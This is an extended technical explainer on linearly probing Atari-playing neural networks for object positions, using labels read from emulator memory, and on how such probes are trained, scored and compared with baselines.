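# Linear probing of Atari agents for object positions, with labels from emulator memory

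## What does it mean to probe an Atari agent for an object's position?

Linear probing of Atari agents tests whether a neural network that plays an Atari 2600 game holds the positions of the game's objects in an easily readable form. A researcher runs the game, records the network's internal activity, reads the true positions from the emulated console's memory, and fits a linear formula that predicts the positions from the activity. If the formula also predicts well on screens that were not used to fit it, the activity carries the positions, but this does not show that the network uses them to choose its moves.

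Pong is a convenient case because it has few objects. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) counts three moving objects (a ball and two paddles) and two score displays. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Pong*, the agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left one. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the left paddle and loses one when it gets past the right. An agent that wins presumably has to represent the ball's position, and at least part of a probe's purpose is to check whether it does.

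### What goes in and what comes out

Most research on Atari agents runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE is a software layer around Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. It produces a screen 210 pixels high and 160 wide 60 times per second of game time, and it tracks the score. It accepts one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button), though Pong needs only six.

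Agents rarely get the screen in that form. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the usual preprocessing method with their deep Q-network, or DQN. They turned each frame grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels, cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four frames into one input of 28,224 numbers for each decision. Frames are stacked because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Most agents also hold each action for several frames, commonly four, so the oldest and newest frames in the stack are about a fifth of a second apart. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses four grey 84 by 84 frames as its agents' input.

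One exception is *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019), which brought linear probes to Atari on a large scale and used full-size frames without stacking. A single frame is enough to probe for the ball's position, but a probe couldn't recover the ball's velocity from such a network because one frame doesn't show motion.

DQN outputs one number for each available action, an estimate of the future score after taking it. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except for an occasional random move. Other agents output a probability for each action and choose one at random according to those probabilities.

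### Encoder, representation, policy

A probe examines the layers between the 28,224 input numbers and the handful of outputs. In DQN, the first two layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture and respond to local patterns. A third layer condenses the result into 256 numbers. The last layer is linear, so each action's value is a weighted sum of those 256 numbers plus a constant.

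The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns the input into a vector of numbers. The *representation* is the vector it produces for a given input, here the 256 activations. The *policy* is the whole mapping from the agent's observations to its actions, so it includes the encoder and everything after it. We call the final linear step from the representation to the actions the *action layer*.

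This design has no dedicated place for the ball's position. As Delfosse and colleagues point out, ordinary deep agents have no explicit step that turns the picture into a list of objects. If the ball's height is somewhere among the 256 activations, it may be encoded in one of them or spread across a hundred. Looking at them one by one is unlikely to settle which, so we need a probe.

### The console's memory as an answer key

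To check whether the activations contain the ball's height, a researcher needs the true height for tens of thousands of frames. People would have to label that many photographs by hand, but an Atari game already stores the ball's position because the program needs it to move and draw the ball. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory (*Learning to Play*, 2026), and the coordinates of the ball and both paddles are somewhere in those bytes.

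ALE can provide the memory along with the screen at every step, but it doesn't specify what each byte means, and working that out takes skill. For Pong, Anand and colleagues settled on six values: two for the ball, one for each paddle, and the two scores. A *RAM label* is a value that a researcher computes from memory and attaches to a frame.

A pixel-based network never receives these bytes as input. Mnih and colleagues state that DQN learned from the video, the rewards, the end-of-game signals and the list of possible actions, with no access to the emulator's internal state. So if a formula can recover the ball's height from the representation, that information must have come from the picture, and the encoder must have preserved it.

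### The probe itself

To probe a trained agent for the ball's height in Pong, researchers first freeze the agent's weights. The agent or some other player then plays the game, and at each step the researchers save the agent's representation and the ball's height from emulator memory. They fit a linear map from the representation to the height by choosing one weight per activation and a constant, so that the weighted sum plus the constant is as close as possible to the true height. This map is the *linear probe*. The researchers then apply it to frames that were not used for fitting, and if its predictions are good, the ball's height is *decodable* from the representation.

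The encoder must stay frozen while the probe is fitted. Otherwise, the encoder would learn to represent the ball's height during fitting, and the result would not show what information the encoder contained before.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. They worked with image classifiers and mostly trained probes to predict the same labels as the network itself. But they noted that other labels would work just as well, and posed the general question of whether a part of the model contains any information about a certain factor. In work on Atari, that factor might be the height of the ball. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea in language research to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers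 on word vectors to predict grammatical properties.

### Why a linear map?

The probe is linear, about the weakest tool available, mainly because a stronger one would succeed too easily. The frames that enter the network contain the ball's full position, and a few lines of ordinary image code can find it by colour. A large enough probe could learn to do the same from any layer that preserves the picture, and its success would then come mostly from what the probe had learned rather than what the agent had.

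Alain and Bengio note that, by information theory, no layer can contain more information about the input image than the layer before it, since each is computed from the last. Yet when they probed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last of its main blocks. The deeper layers had put the remaining information into a form that a linear map could use. A linear probe tests whether information is present in that form, which is a narrower question than whether it is present at all.

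For Atari agents, it is arguably right to test only for information that can be read linearly, at least at the last stage before the output. DQN's action layer is linear, so it could also extract anything that a linear probe extracts from the 256 activations feeding into it. *Use and usability* (2026) records the same justification in neuroscience, where simple decoders approximate what the next brain area could read in a single step. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, because several non-linear steps separate them from the action.

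Linear classifiers also have the practical advantage that fitting them is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. If a linear probe fails, poor optimisation is therefore a less likely explanation. Alain and Bengio thought it was too early to give up convexity by using multi-layer probes.

Belinkov describes an objection to using only linear probes from Pimentel and colleagues, who argued that the best way to estimate how much information a network holds is to use the most complex probe available. They are right about that question, and linear probes can miss information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the sequences in a clearly non-linear way. If a linear probe fails to find the ball's position, the agent may therefore still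 encode it non-linearly.

A linear probe can score well even if the agent's training contributed nothing. On a raw Pong frame, a sum of the pixels between the paddles, each weighted by its row, would track the ball's vertical position without any neural network. Alain and Bengio saw something similar with handwritten digits, where passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good score is therefore evidence about the agent's training only when compared with a baseline, such as the same probe on raw pixels or on an untrained network.

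### Decodable is not the same as used

Suppose a probe reads the ball's height from a Pong agent's representation almost without error. The height can then be decoded, but the agent's policy may not use it. Here, a policy *uses* a position if changing the position's value in the representation, with everything else held fixed, changes the agent's actions.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the answers come apart. Let the representation have just two features, each running from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top. The first, h₁, is the height of the opponent's paddle. The second, h₂, is the height of the ball. The action layer computes a score for moving up,

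score(up) = 2·h₁ + 0·h₂ − 1,

and the score for moving down is the same number with the opposite sign. The agent takes whichever is larger. A probe for the ball's height has an easy job: give h₁ a weight of 0 and h₂ a weight of 1, and it is right every time.

| Case | h₁ (opponent's paddle) | h₂ (ball) | score(up) | Action | Probe's reading of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | up | 0.3 |
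| Only h₂ changed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | up | 0.9 |
| Only h₁ changed | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | down | 0.3 |

The ball's position is perfectly decodable, but the agent doesn't use it and instead chooses its actions based on the opponent. A better probe would not reveal this, because probing does not involve the action layer's weights.

Training is unlikely to produce a weight of exactly zero, but there are ordinary ways to get the same effect. The reward-trained agents that Anand and colleagues probed were trained with an algorithm called PPO and have two linear layers on top of one encoder. One layer picks actions, and the other estimates how much reward is still to come, which provides a baseline for training. The ball's position could matter a great deal to that estimate and very little to the choice of action, and the encoder would represent it either way. In DQN, even a feature with a large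 weight has no effect on the choice of action if the weight is the *same* for every action, because it raises or lowers all the values together and the highest stays the highest. This could happen when the ball is far away and heading for the opponent, so that no move matters much yet.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formalizes the general point. It defines decodability jointly for a representation, a family of permitted decoders and a tolerance for error, so calling a variable "decodable" without specifying the decoders is incomplete. By its definition, a classifier uses a variable if forcing that variable to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. One of its propositions is that decodability does not imply use, and the toy network is an example.

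The opposite mismatch is also possible, where the policy depends on an object's position but a probe recovers it poorly. For example, a representation might have a single feature that is 1 when the ball is above the agent's paddle and 0 when it is below. Moving the ball from above the paddle to below it would flip the action, so the policy depends on the ball's position, but a probe for the ball's exact height would do badly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that belonged to the objects, but swapping those parts for others did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

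In a case closer to game-playing, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* that a linear probe on a robot policy's activations could predict 95% of the variance in task progress. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction, as if the task were further advanced, but the robot's actions did not move towards those of the later stage. This is limited evidence that the policy does not use progress information. Probes on the following layers detected no change in progress either, so the edit seems to have been lost almost immediately, and the policy may well track progress by some other route. The experiment does show that a probe can find a direction that the rest of the network does not respond to.

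Winning at Pong does not show that an agent is using the ball. Atari games are deterministic, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the general documentation for ALE, warns that an agent can reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Current versions guard against this with "sticky" actions. A quarter of the time, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, so a memorised sequence soon no longer fits the state of the game.

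## How are object positions read from emulator memory, and how accurate are they?

Only a few of the console's 128 bytes of RAM hold positions, and someone has to find them separately for each game. Two public projects have done this. The Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), which Anand and colleagues released with their 2019 probing study, names the bytes and returns their raw values. OCAtari, from Delfosse and colleagues, converts the bytes into a list of objects with screen positions.

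### AtariARI: names for the bytes

A disassembler translates the machine code on an Atari cartridge into instructions a person can follow. A post in the AtariAge forum thread *ram bits info for atari 2600 games* explains how to do this with Stella, the emulator inside ALE. You load the game and play it for a while, trying different actions and game variations, so that Stella can analyse how the program uses each part of the cartridge. Then you open the debugger and save the listing. In the post's example, the 1980 game *Adventure*, the listing labels one byte of memory "ram_80", which only gives its address. According to the post, finding out what the game stores there is possible but "will take a lot of work".

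Anand and colleagues avoided much of that work by consulting disassemblies that already had comments, from Steve Engelhardt's online archive and the AtariAge forums. They found and verified important variables in 22 games and packaged the results as a wrapper, a layer of code around the game that returns the named values with every frame.

Their labels fall into five categories. (The paper announces six and then names five.) The counts for three of the games show how uneven the coverage is:

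| Category | All 22 games | Pong | Breakout | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 39 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Small-object position | 27 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other position | 124 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 49 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | 0 | 31 | 5 |
| Sum | 309 | 6 | 35 | 15 |

The paper gives the total as 308, but its category totals add up to 309. The error is in the Asteroids row, where the five categories sum to 42 but the printed total is 41. The other 21 rows add up.

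Of the 309 labels, 190 are coordinates, each a single x or y value. Each paddle in Pong needs only one because it moves only up and down. The "other position" category covers enemies and large objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and the ice floes in Frostbite. Asteroids and Berzerk account for 49 of its 124 labels.

Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, has only three position labels, the paddle's x and the ball's x and y. Most of its 31 miscellaneous labels record which bricks are still there. The wall has 108 bricks, so several must share a byte. A probe's average over all of Breakout's labels would therefore mostly reflect the bricks, and anyone interested in the ball has to look up its two labels separately.

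AtariARI returns the values the game stores, which need not be screen coordinates. The notebook *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge*, from the Int-HRL project, prints all 15 labels for one moment of that game. The player's y is 235, a skull's is 240 and another monster's is 254. The screen has only 210 rows, so the game must store height on some other scale. The x values, 46, 58 and 132, would fit on a screen 160 pixels wide, but they still might not be screen columns.

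Delfosse and colleagues criticise AtariARI because the values it reads from memory don't always directly give an object's position on the screen. Their example is Kangaroo, a game of platforms and ladders that stores part of the player's position as category codes for height. Someone who reads the byte without knowing the code can't place the kangaroo on the screen. Even when a byte is an ordinary coordinate, the game may add a constant when it draws the sprite, so the sprite appears offset from the stored position.

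### OCAtari: from bytes to objects

OCAtari has one extractor for the picture and another for the memory. It used the picture extractor to build the memory extractor.

The vision method relies on handwritten rules. Atari games draw most objects in a small number of fixed colours, so a filter can keep only the pixels of the ball's colour, for example, and put a box around them. Colour alone isn't always enough, since in Pong the opponent's paddle and score have the same colour. The rules therefore include position priors, which restrict where an object can be. In Pong, the score is always above the playing field and the paddle is always inside it. *Object-Centric Atari Environments*, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, describes the method as returning x, y, width, height and colour for each object.

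The filter works for visible objects. If one object covers another, or two objects of the same colour touch, it can lose one or merge them. Reading positions from memory avoids this problem because the game also stores the positions of hidden objects.

To build the memory method, a person or an agent plays the game while the vision method records the objects' positions. A script then computes the correlation between each recorded coordinate and each of the 128 bytes of RAM. A byte that rises and falls with the ball's height is a candidate for storing it.

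Correlation can pick out the wrong byte, though. The computer's paddle in Pong follows the ball, so the byte for that paddle's height will correlate with the ball's height as well. The researchers settle such cases by editing. They overwrite one byte while the game is running and watch the screen. If the ball jumps, the byte controls the ball, and if the paddle jumps, it was the paddle's byte all along. OCAtari's documentation lists scripts for these steps under the names "Find Correlation", "Causative RAM" and "Alter RAM while playing". (Researchers can also edit memory to change the game itself and test an agent's reaction, which is a different use of the same trick.)

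The last step is to decode the byte. For a ball, this may only require subtracting a constant from each of two bytes. Other objects need an anchor, which is a reference point that the game stores, and an offset, which is the object's distance from that point. In Space Invaders, for example, the screen starts with 36 invaders, but AtariARI has just two "other position" labels for the game. Two numbers can be enough because the invaders move in formation, so each one's position can be calculated from a single anchor and the fixed spacing. The decoder also needs data on which invaders the player has already shot.

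OCAtari version 2.2.1 lists 55 games, and Delfosse and colleagues mark all except BeamRider as complete for ordinary object extraction. These 54 games include all 22 that AtariARI covers.

### How closely do the two extractors agree?

Delfosse and colleagues checked the memory method by comparing its detections with those of the vision method on 500 frames per game, taken while trained agents played. Two detections counted as a match if their positions were within 5 pixels of each other. The team measured agreement with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of objects that the method finds), which is low if either of them is low. The mean F1 was 93.9% on the seven games where they also compared OCAtari with SPACE and SPOC, two methods that train networks to discover objects in frames without labels.

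If precision and recall were equal, 93.9% would mean that about six in every hundred objects had no match. It isn't obvious which extractor is wrong in those cases. When a sprite is behind another one, the memory method may list it correctly but be marked wrong because the vision method can't detect it. The project's instructions warn that the object lists can differ between the two modes.

The comparison could also overstate accuracy. The team used the vision method to find the bytes, so the two extractors aren't independent. An error in the colour rules could carry over into the decoding formula, and the shared mistake would count as agreement. Trained agents also tend to visit only part of a game, and 500 frames may not include a rare enemy or a later level.

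How much the 5-pixel margin matters, even for an object as small as the ball in Pong, depends on how the researcher scores the probe. A regression probe predicts a number and is usually scored by R², the share of the label's variance that it predicts. If an object is equally likely to be in any of the screen's 160 columns, the variance of its horizontal position is (160² − 1)/12, or about 2,133. If every label were wrong by the full 5 pixels, to the left or right at random, the errors would have a variance of 25, which would lower a perfect probe's R² by only about 1%.

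The same errors would limit a classifier that predicts the exact column to at most 50% accuracy, because two labels would be equally likely even given the true position. AtariARI's own probes are classifiers of this kind, with one class for each of the 256 values a byte can take.

### Which faults in the labels harm a probe?

A constant offset doesn't harm either kind of probe. If the byte is always the screen row plus 14, a regression absorbs the 14 into its constant, and for a classifier only the names of the classes change. A flipped or stretched axis is just as harmless, so the odd heights in Montezuma's Revenge don't matter when testing whether a network represents the player's height, but they do matter when reporting the error in pixels.

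An offset that changes can make the byte harder to predict. For example, the game might add 8 pixels when a character faces left and nothing when it faces right. A probe can then predict the byte exactly only if the representation also contains the direction the character faces. Otherwise, the regression's R² drops by less than 1%, and the classifier is again right half the time.

#### Packed codes and grids

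Codes can do much more damage to a regression. Imagine a game that divides the screen into ten strips, each 16 pixels wide, and stores an object's x position in a single byte as

byte = 16 × (place within the strip) + (number of the strip).

An object in column 35 is in strip 2 at place 3, so the byte is 50. One pixel to the right, the byte is 66. When the object crosses into the next strip, at column 48, the byte drops from 242 to 3. Even if a representation encodes position perfectly, with one feature exactly proportional to the column x, a linear regression from that feature to the byte has an R² of about 0.02. If the researcher converts the byte to x before fitting, R² is 1.

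The regression's low score would look like strong evidence that the network had lost track of the object's position, but it would be entirely due to the label's strange code. A classifier would avoid this problem because every column still has its own byte value, but small errors hurt classifiers. It is therefore worth converting the bytes to screen coordinates before using either method.

Coarse position labels can make a probe's score misleading. If a byte stores only the floor on which a character stands, a probe can score perfectly with a representation that distinguishes the floors but contains no information about the height of a jump. The score correctly measures how well the probe identifies the floor, but this is an easier task than recovering the character's exact vertical position, which the researcher meant to test.

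#### Objects that aren't there

Games reuse bytes for different data and stop updating bytes they no longer need. When an enemy dies or a ball leaves the field, its last coordinates may stay in memory after it disappears from the screen. A network given only the current frame has no information about that old position. If the coordinates are out of date in 20% of frames, and the leftover values are spread as widely as the real ones, the best possible R² is 0.8.

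A game may instead set a missing object's position to a fixed value, which can raise the probe's score. For example, if a missile is on screen half the time, equally likely to be in any of the 160 columns, the game might set its position byte to 255 the other half. A probe that predicts 255 when the missile is absent and the middle of the screen when it is present gets an R² of 0.88, even though it detects only the missile's presence and not its location. In both cases, the remedy is to find out when the object is present and to fit and score the position probe only on those frames. A separate probe can predict presence.

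Labels can also be ambiguous when objects look identical. AtariARI has 30 "other position" labels for Asteroids, enough for the coordinates of 15 objects. If two rocks of the same shape swapped places in memory, the labels would change but the picture would not. If rocks are assigned to memory locations at random, no probe could do better than chance at telling which rock is which. Anand and colleagues trained an encoder directly on the labels to estimate the best possible result. On frames from random play, its F1 score, which measures how well the classifier predicts the byte values, was 0.98 in Freeway but only 0.52 in Asteroids. Ambiguous labels may be part of why the Asteroids score is so low, though small, fast objects are also hard to see.

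#### Blinking and merged frames

The 2600 can draw only a few movable sprites on each line of the screen. Programmers worked around this limit by drawing some sprites only on every other frame, which players hardly notice on a television. But if an agent receives a frame in which a sprite wasn't drawn, the label is correct even though the object isn't in the picture, and the probe fails for a reason unrelated to the encoder.

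The usual fix for blinking sprites is max-pooling over frames, in which the preprocessing code keeps the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames. Anand and colleagues had the agent hold each action for four frames and max-pooled the last two. Max-pooling preserves a bright sprite that appears in either frame, but it loses a dark sprite that blinks against a bright background, because the background is the brighter of the two.

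Merging also changes how moving objects appear. A bright ball that travels 4 pixels between the two frames appears twice, 4 pixels apart, while the label gives one position. Telling which copy is newer requires knowing the direction of travel, which the unstacked frames used by Anand and colleagues don't show. A regression can predict the midpoint and be off by 2 pixels, which hardly affects R². A classifier that must predict the exact position would again be right only about half the time, unless something else in the image indicates the direction.

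The timing of the memory read can cause the same ambiguity. Some games update the coordinates after drawing the screen, so coordinates read at the end of a frame are the positions in the next frame. A simple check is to draw each label as a box on its frame and look through a few hundred frames, including some with fast movement and some just after an object disappears.

### What the labels leave out

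Delfosse and colleagues count 16 of AtariARI's 22 games as having complete information. The other six each lack a label for something that matters for play.

The labels can have large gaps even in familiar games. AtariARI has 17 labels for Ms. Pac-Man. Two are the player's coordinates and ten are other positions, enough for the x and y coordinates of four ghosts and a piece of fruit. None describes the maze, so even successful probes for all 17 variables would not show whether the network represents the walls, which affect every move. The labels also leave out whether a ghost has turned blue. The player can eat blue ghosts but is killed by the others, so two ghosts in the same place can call for opposite moves. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / mila-iqia/atari-representation-learning issues and pull requests*, a copy of the AtariARI project's list of queries and proposed changes, a proposal to add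 the blue ghosts had been open for more than three years.

Velocity is missing as well. Ecosyste.ms also shows an open question from a user asking how to get the direction and velocity of Pong's ball. One answer is to subtract the previous label from the current one. If the agent holds each action for four frames, a difference of 8 in the ball's x means an average of 2 pixels per frame. The difference doesn't give the ball's velocity when the ball bounces between readings or when a new ball appears after a point, so the researcher has to remove those frames. A constant offset cancels out in the subtraction. Small errors matter more than they did for position, because if each label can be wrong by a pixel in either direction, the difference can be wrong by 2, a quarter of the movement in this example.

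## How is a linear probe trained and scored, and what do its numbers mean?

Once every frame is labeled, the researcher chooses a linear map to fit and a way to score it. Anand and colleagues chose classifiers rather than regressions for AtariARI, and later work has followed them. For example, *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024) reports linear-probe accuracy and F1 on 19 of the games. The choice matters because the same predictions can score almost 1 on one measure and 0 on the other.

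### AtariARI's protocol

The frames come from an agent that moves at random or from a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. Eight copies of the agent, each initialised differently, collect them. The PPO agent makes a random move 20% of the time to vary the frames. Each probe gets 35,000 frames for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Since the agent holds each action for four frames and the researchers keep one frame per action, the training set covers about 39 minutes of play. The researchers also ensure that no test frame duplicates a training frame.

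The frozen encoder turns each frame into a vector h of 256 numbers. For each variable, such as the ball's x, the researchers train a separate classifier with one class for every value a byte can take, from 0 to 255. (It is a coincidence that there are also 256 features.) The classifier computes a score for each value k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

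p(k) = exp(score(k)) / Σ_j exp(score(j))

Here w_k is a list of 256 weights and b_k is a constant called the bias. The prediction is the value with the highest probability. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one frame is −log p(y), where y is the true value. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 values has a loss of 5.55, and one that gives the true value a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The researchers train on 64 frames at a time with a learning rate of 0.0003, lower that rate when the validation loss stops falling, and stop training early.

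The paper drops any variable whose entropy is below 0.6. Entropy is −Σ q_k log q_k, where q_k is the share of frames with value k, and it is 0 for a variable that never changes. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. A two-valued variable is kept if its rarer value appears in at least 29% of frames with natural logarithms, or 15% with base 2. The horizontal position of a ball spread evenly over 160 columns has an entropy of 5.1 with natural logarithms and 7.3 with base 2, so the filter mainly removes variables that rarely change, such as a brick that random play seldom reaches. A better player reaches more bricks, so averages for random play and for better play may cover different variables.

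#### How the F1 scores are averaged

A classifier with 256 classes has a separate F1 for each class. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lists three ways to combine them. "Micro" pools all the predictions, "macro" takes the plain mean over classes, and "weighted" weights each class by its share of the true labels. Anand and colleagues don't specify which they used, but we can be nearly certain from their results.

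The F1 scores are most likely weighted averages over classes, which keeps them close to plain accuracy except when accuracy is low. The scores of a majority guess, which always predicts the most common value, support this. If that value makes up a share p of the frames, the guess has a precision of p, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for that class, and an F1 of 0 for every other class. For small objects under random play, its mean accuracy is 0.23 and its mean F1 is 0.14. Micro averaging would make the two equal when each frame gets one prediction. With macro averaging, a p of 0.23 would give an F1 of 0.14 only if the object took about three different values, and a ball takes dozens. Weighted averaging gives 2p²/(1 + p), which is 0.09 if p is 0.23 for every variable and more if p differs between them.

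The Boxing results imply that a game's reported score is the mean of its category means. One encoder's F1 scores on the seven Boxing variables average 0.62, but its reported score for the game is 0.58, which is the mean of the three category means (0.465 for the player's position, 0.445 for the opponent's and 0.833 for the clock and scores). In Breakout, this method gives the ball's two coordinates as much weight as all 31 miscellaneous labels together, provided the entropy filter leaves at least one label in each category.

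### Regression probes

A regression probe has one list of weights and one constant, and it predicts the position as ŷ = w · h + b. *Ridge regression* chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training frames. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, two nearly identical features could get huge weights of opposite sign that cancel on the training frames and misfire on new ones. The researcher picks the strength of the penalty, λ, on the validation frames. A direct formula gives the best w and b, so there is no learning rate to set and no question of when to stop.

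The usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², computed on test frames, where ȳ is the mean position. A ridge probe on 256 features has 257 parameters. AtariARI's classifier, also called linear, has 65,792, which is 256 times as many.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, used ridge regression to probe a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next. The environment was a single point moving between two rooms, which is simpler than any Atari game. The probe used 4,000 held-out frames, split 80/20, and recovered the point's position with an R² of 0.9977.

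### The same predictions under both scores

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of 160 columns, so that its position has a variance of about 2,133. Three imaginary probes show how far the two scores can diverge:

| What the probe predicts | Exact-match accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A column one pixel away from the true one, every time | 0 | 0.9995 |
| The exact column in 90% of frames, a random column in the rest | 0.90 | 0.80 |
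| The middle of whichever half of the screen the object is in | about 0.01 | 0.75 |

The first probe's squared error is always 1, so its R² is 1 − 1/2,133. Its predictions would be accurate enough to play the game with, but AtariARI's scoring would give it an F1 of 0. Cross-entropy also ignores how close a wrong column is to the true one, because it depends only on the probability the probe assigns to the true column.

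R² misleads in the other direction. The third probe only distinguishes left from right, yet it gets 0.75. The typical (root-mean-square) error in pixels is the label's standard deviation, here 46 pixels, times √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.9 therefore means an error of about 15 pixels, and 0.99 means 4.6, which can still be enough for a paddle to miss a ball. For an object that moves over a narrower range, the same R² means a smaller error.

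Exact matching also puts most playing agents at a disadvantage, because they see shrunken frames. Anand and colleagues warn in their software's instructions that probing results won't be accurate on such frames. A frame 84 pixels wide has about one pixel for every two columns of the original, so neighbouring positions of a small object can look nearly alike, though this has almost no effect on a regression.

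### Can a classifier read a plain coordinate?

If an encoder stores the ball's column x as a single feature, h = x, a regression can recover it with a weight of 1. A softmax classifier can recover it too, but this is less obvious, because each class's score is a straight line in x, and each of the 160 lines has to be the highest exactly where x is closest to its own column.

It can be done. We want the probability of column k to fall off with its distance from x, so we ask for p(k) proportional to exp(−c(x − k)²), where c sets how sharp the peak is. Expanding the square gives

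−c(x − k)² = −cx² + 2ckx − ck²

The term −cx² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score for column k is linear in x, with weight 2ck and bias −ck². For x = 3 and c = 1, columns 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the probe predicts column 3. Plotted against x, the score for column k is the tangent to the parabola cx² at x = k, and it is the highest of these lines around that point.

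Training is unlikely to find these weights accurately. At x = k, the correct column scores only c higher than its two neighbours. If its bias is too low by more than c, that column never has the highest score. The biases reach −6,400c even when x is measured from the centre of the screen, so the largest ones have to be correct to within about one part in 6,400. Changing c doesn't help because the biases and the tolerance both scale with it.

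The learning rate adds a second difficulty. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. At 0.0003 a step, a bias would need about 21 million steps to reach −6,400, the value for c = 1. One pass through 35,000 frames in batches of 64 takes only 547 steps. If training stops long before the bias reaches that value, c is small and the peak in the probabilities is broad. With c = 0.001, the peak has a standard deviation of 22 columns. The column with the highest probability is then often wrong, though the centre of the peak may be nearly right.

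The classifier can predict the ball's position much more easily if the encoder spreads it over many features, each active when the ball is in a particular narrow strip of the screen. Moderate weights are then enough, and a regression can also read the position from these features. F1 for a ball can therefore be low even if the encoder represents the coordinate as one precise number, which an agent's linear action layer could use directly. A ridge probe run on the same frames would detect that number.

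### What should a score be compared with?

Researchers commonly use five comparisons, each of which excludes a different explanation for a score. Anand and colleagues report three of them (the majority guess, an untrained network and a network trained on the labels). These are their F1 scores on frames from random play:

| Category | Majority guess | Untrained network | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
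| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Agent position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mean over the 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The majority guess shows how much of a score comes from lopsided labels. It scores 0.33 in Bowling, where many of the labeled values rarely change, and 0.01 in Boxing. R² has a similar baseline built in, because always guessing the mean scores 0.

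The untrained network has the same layers as the encoder but random weights. Probes on it scored 0.44 on average, and that much of a trained encoder's score can't be attributed to training. Random filters respond differently when a large object moves, and a probe can learn to use those differences. In Freeway, probes on the untrained network scored 0.50, while the majority guess scored 0.01. For small objects they barely beat the majority guess, presumably because a few pixels hardly affect a random mixture of the whole screen. Training therefore has the most room to improve scores for small objects.

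Probing the raw pixels tests whether the position was already linearly readable before any network processed the frame. The comparison with a probe on 256 features isn't quite even, because a full frame has 33,600 pixels. The pixel probe therefore has 131 times as many inputs, almost as many as there are training frames. It can overfit badly, so a poor result is informative only if the probe was trained with a strong penalty on its weights.

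Shuffling the labels among the frames destroys any relation between the picture and the position. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on test frames, and if it does, the code probably has a mistake. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geographical knowledge, used shuffling to scale its regression errors. It repeated the shuffle ten times and reported 1 minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the mean error of the probes trained on shuffled labels. With squared errors, this score is close to R², because a regression trained on shuffled labels can do little except predict the mean.

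The network trained on the labels learns its encoder and probe together, so its score estimates the best result possible with those frames and labels. Without that estimate, one might blame an encoder for missing something that no encoder could find. Anand and colleagues call the score a best-case bound, but other encoders can exceed it. In Bowling, an encoder trained without labels scored 0.96, while this network scored 0.95. One possible reason is that a network can overfit a limited set of labelled frames.

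How good a score is depends on these reference points. For small objects, an F1 of 0.5 is two thirds of the way from the untrained network's score to that of the network trained on the labels. For score displays and clocks, 0.5 is below the untrained network's score. The reference points also depend on which agent played. On frames from the PPO agents, the untrained network's mean falls to 0.38 and the supervised network's to 0.78, so a score should be compared with baselines from the same set of frames. None of the five reference points would reveal that a probe is inferring the ball's height from the position of a paddle that follows the ball.

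### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, so some of its success may come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this for language models. In their real task, a probe predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of a model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

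Unlike plain shuffling, where nothing carries over to the test set, this lets a probe reuse the label it memorised for a word, because the same words appear again.

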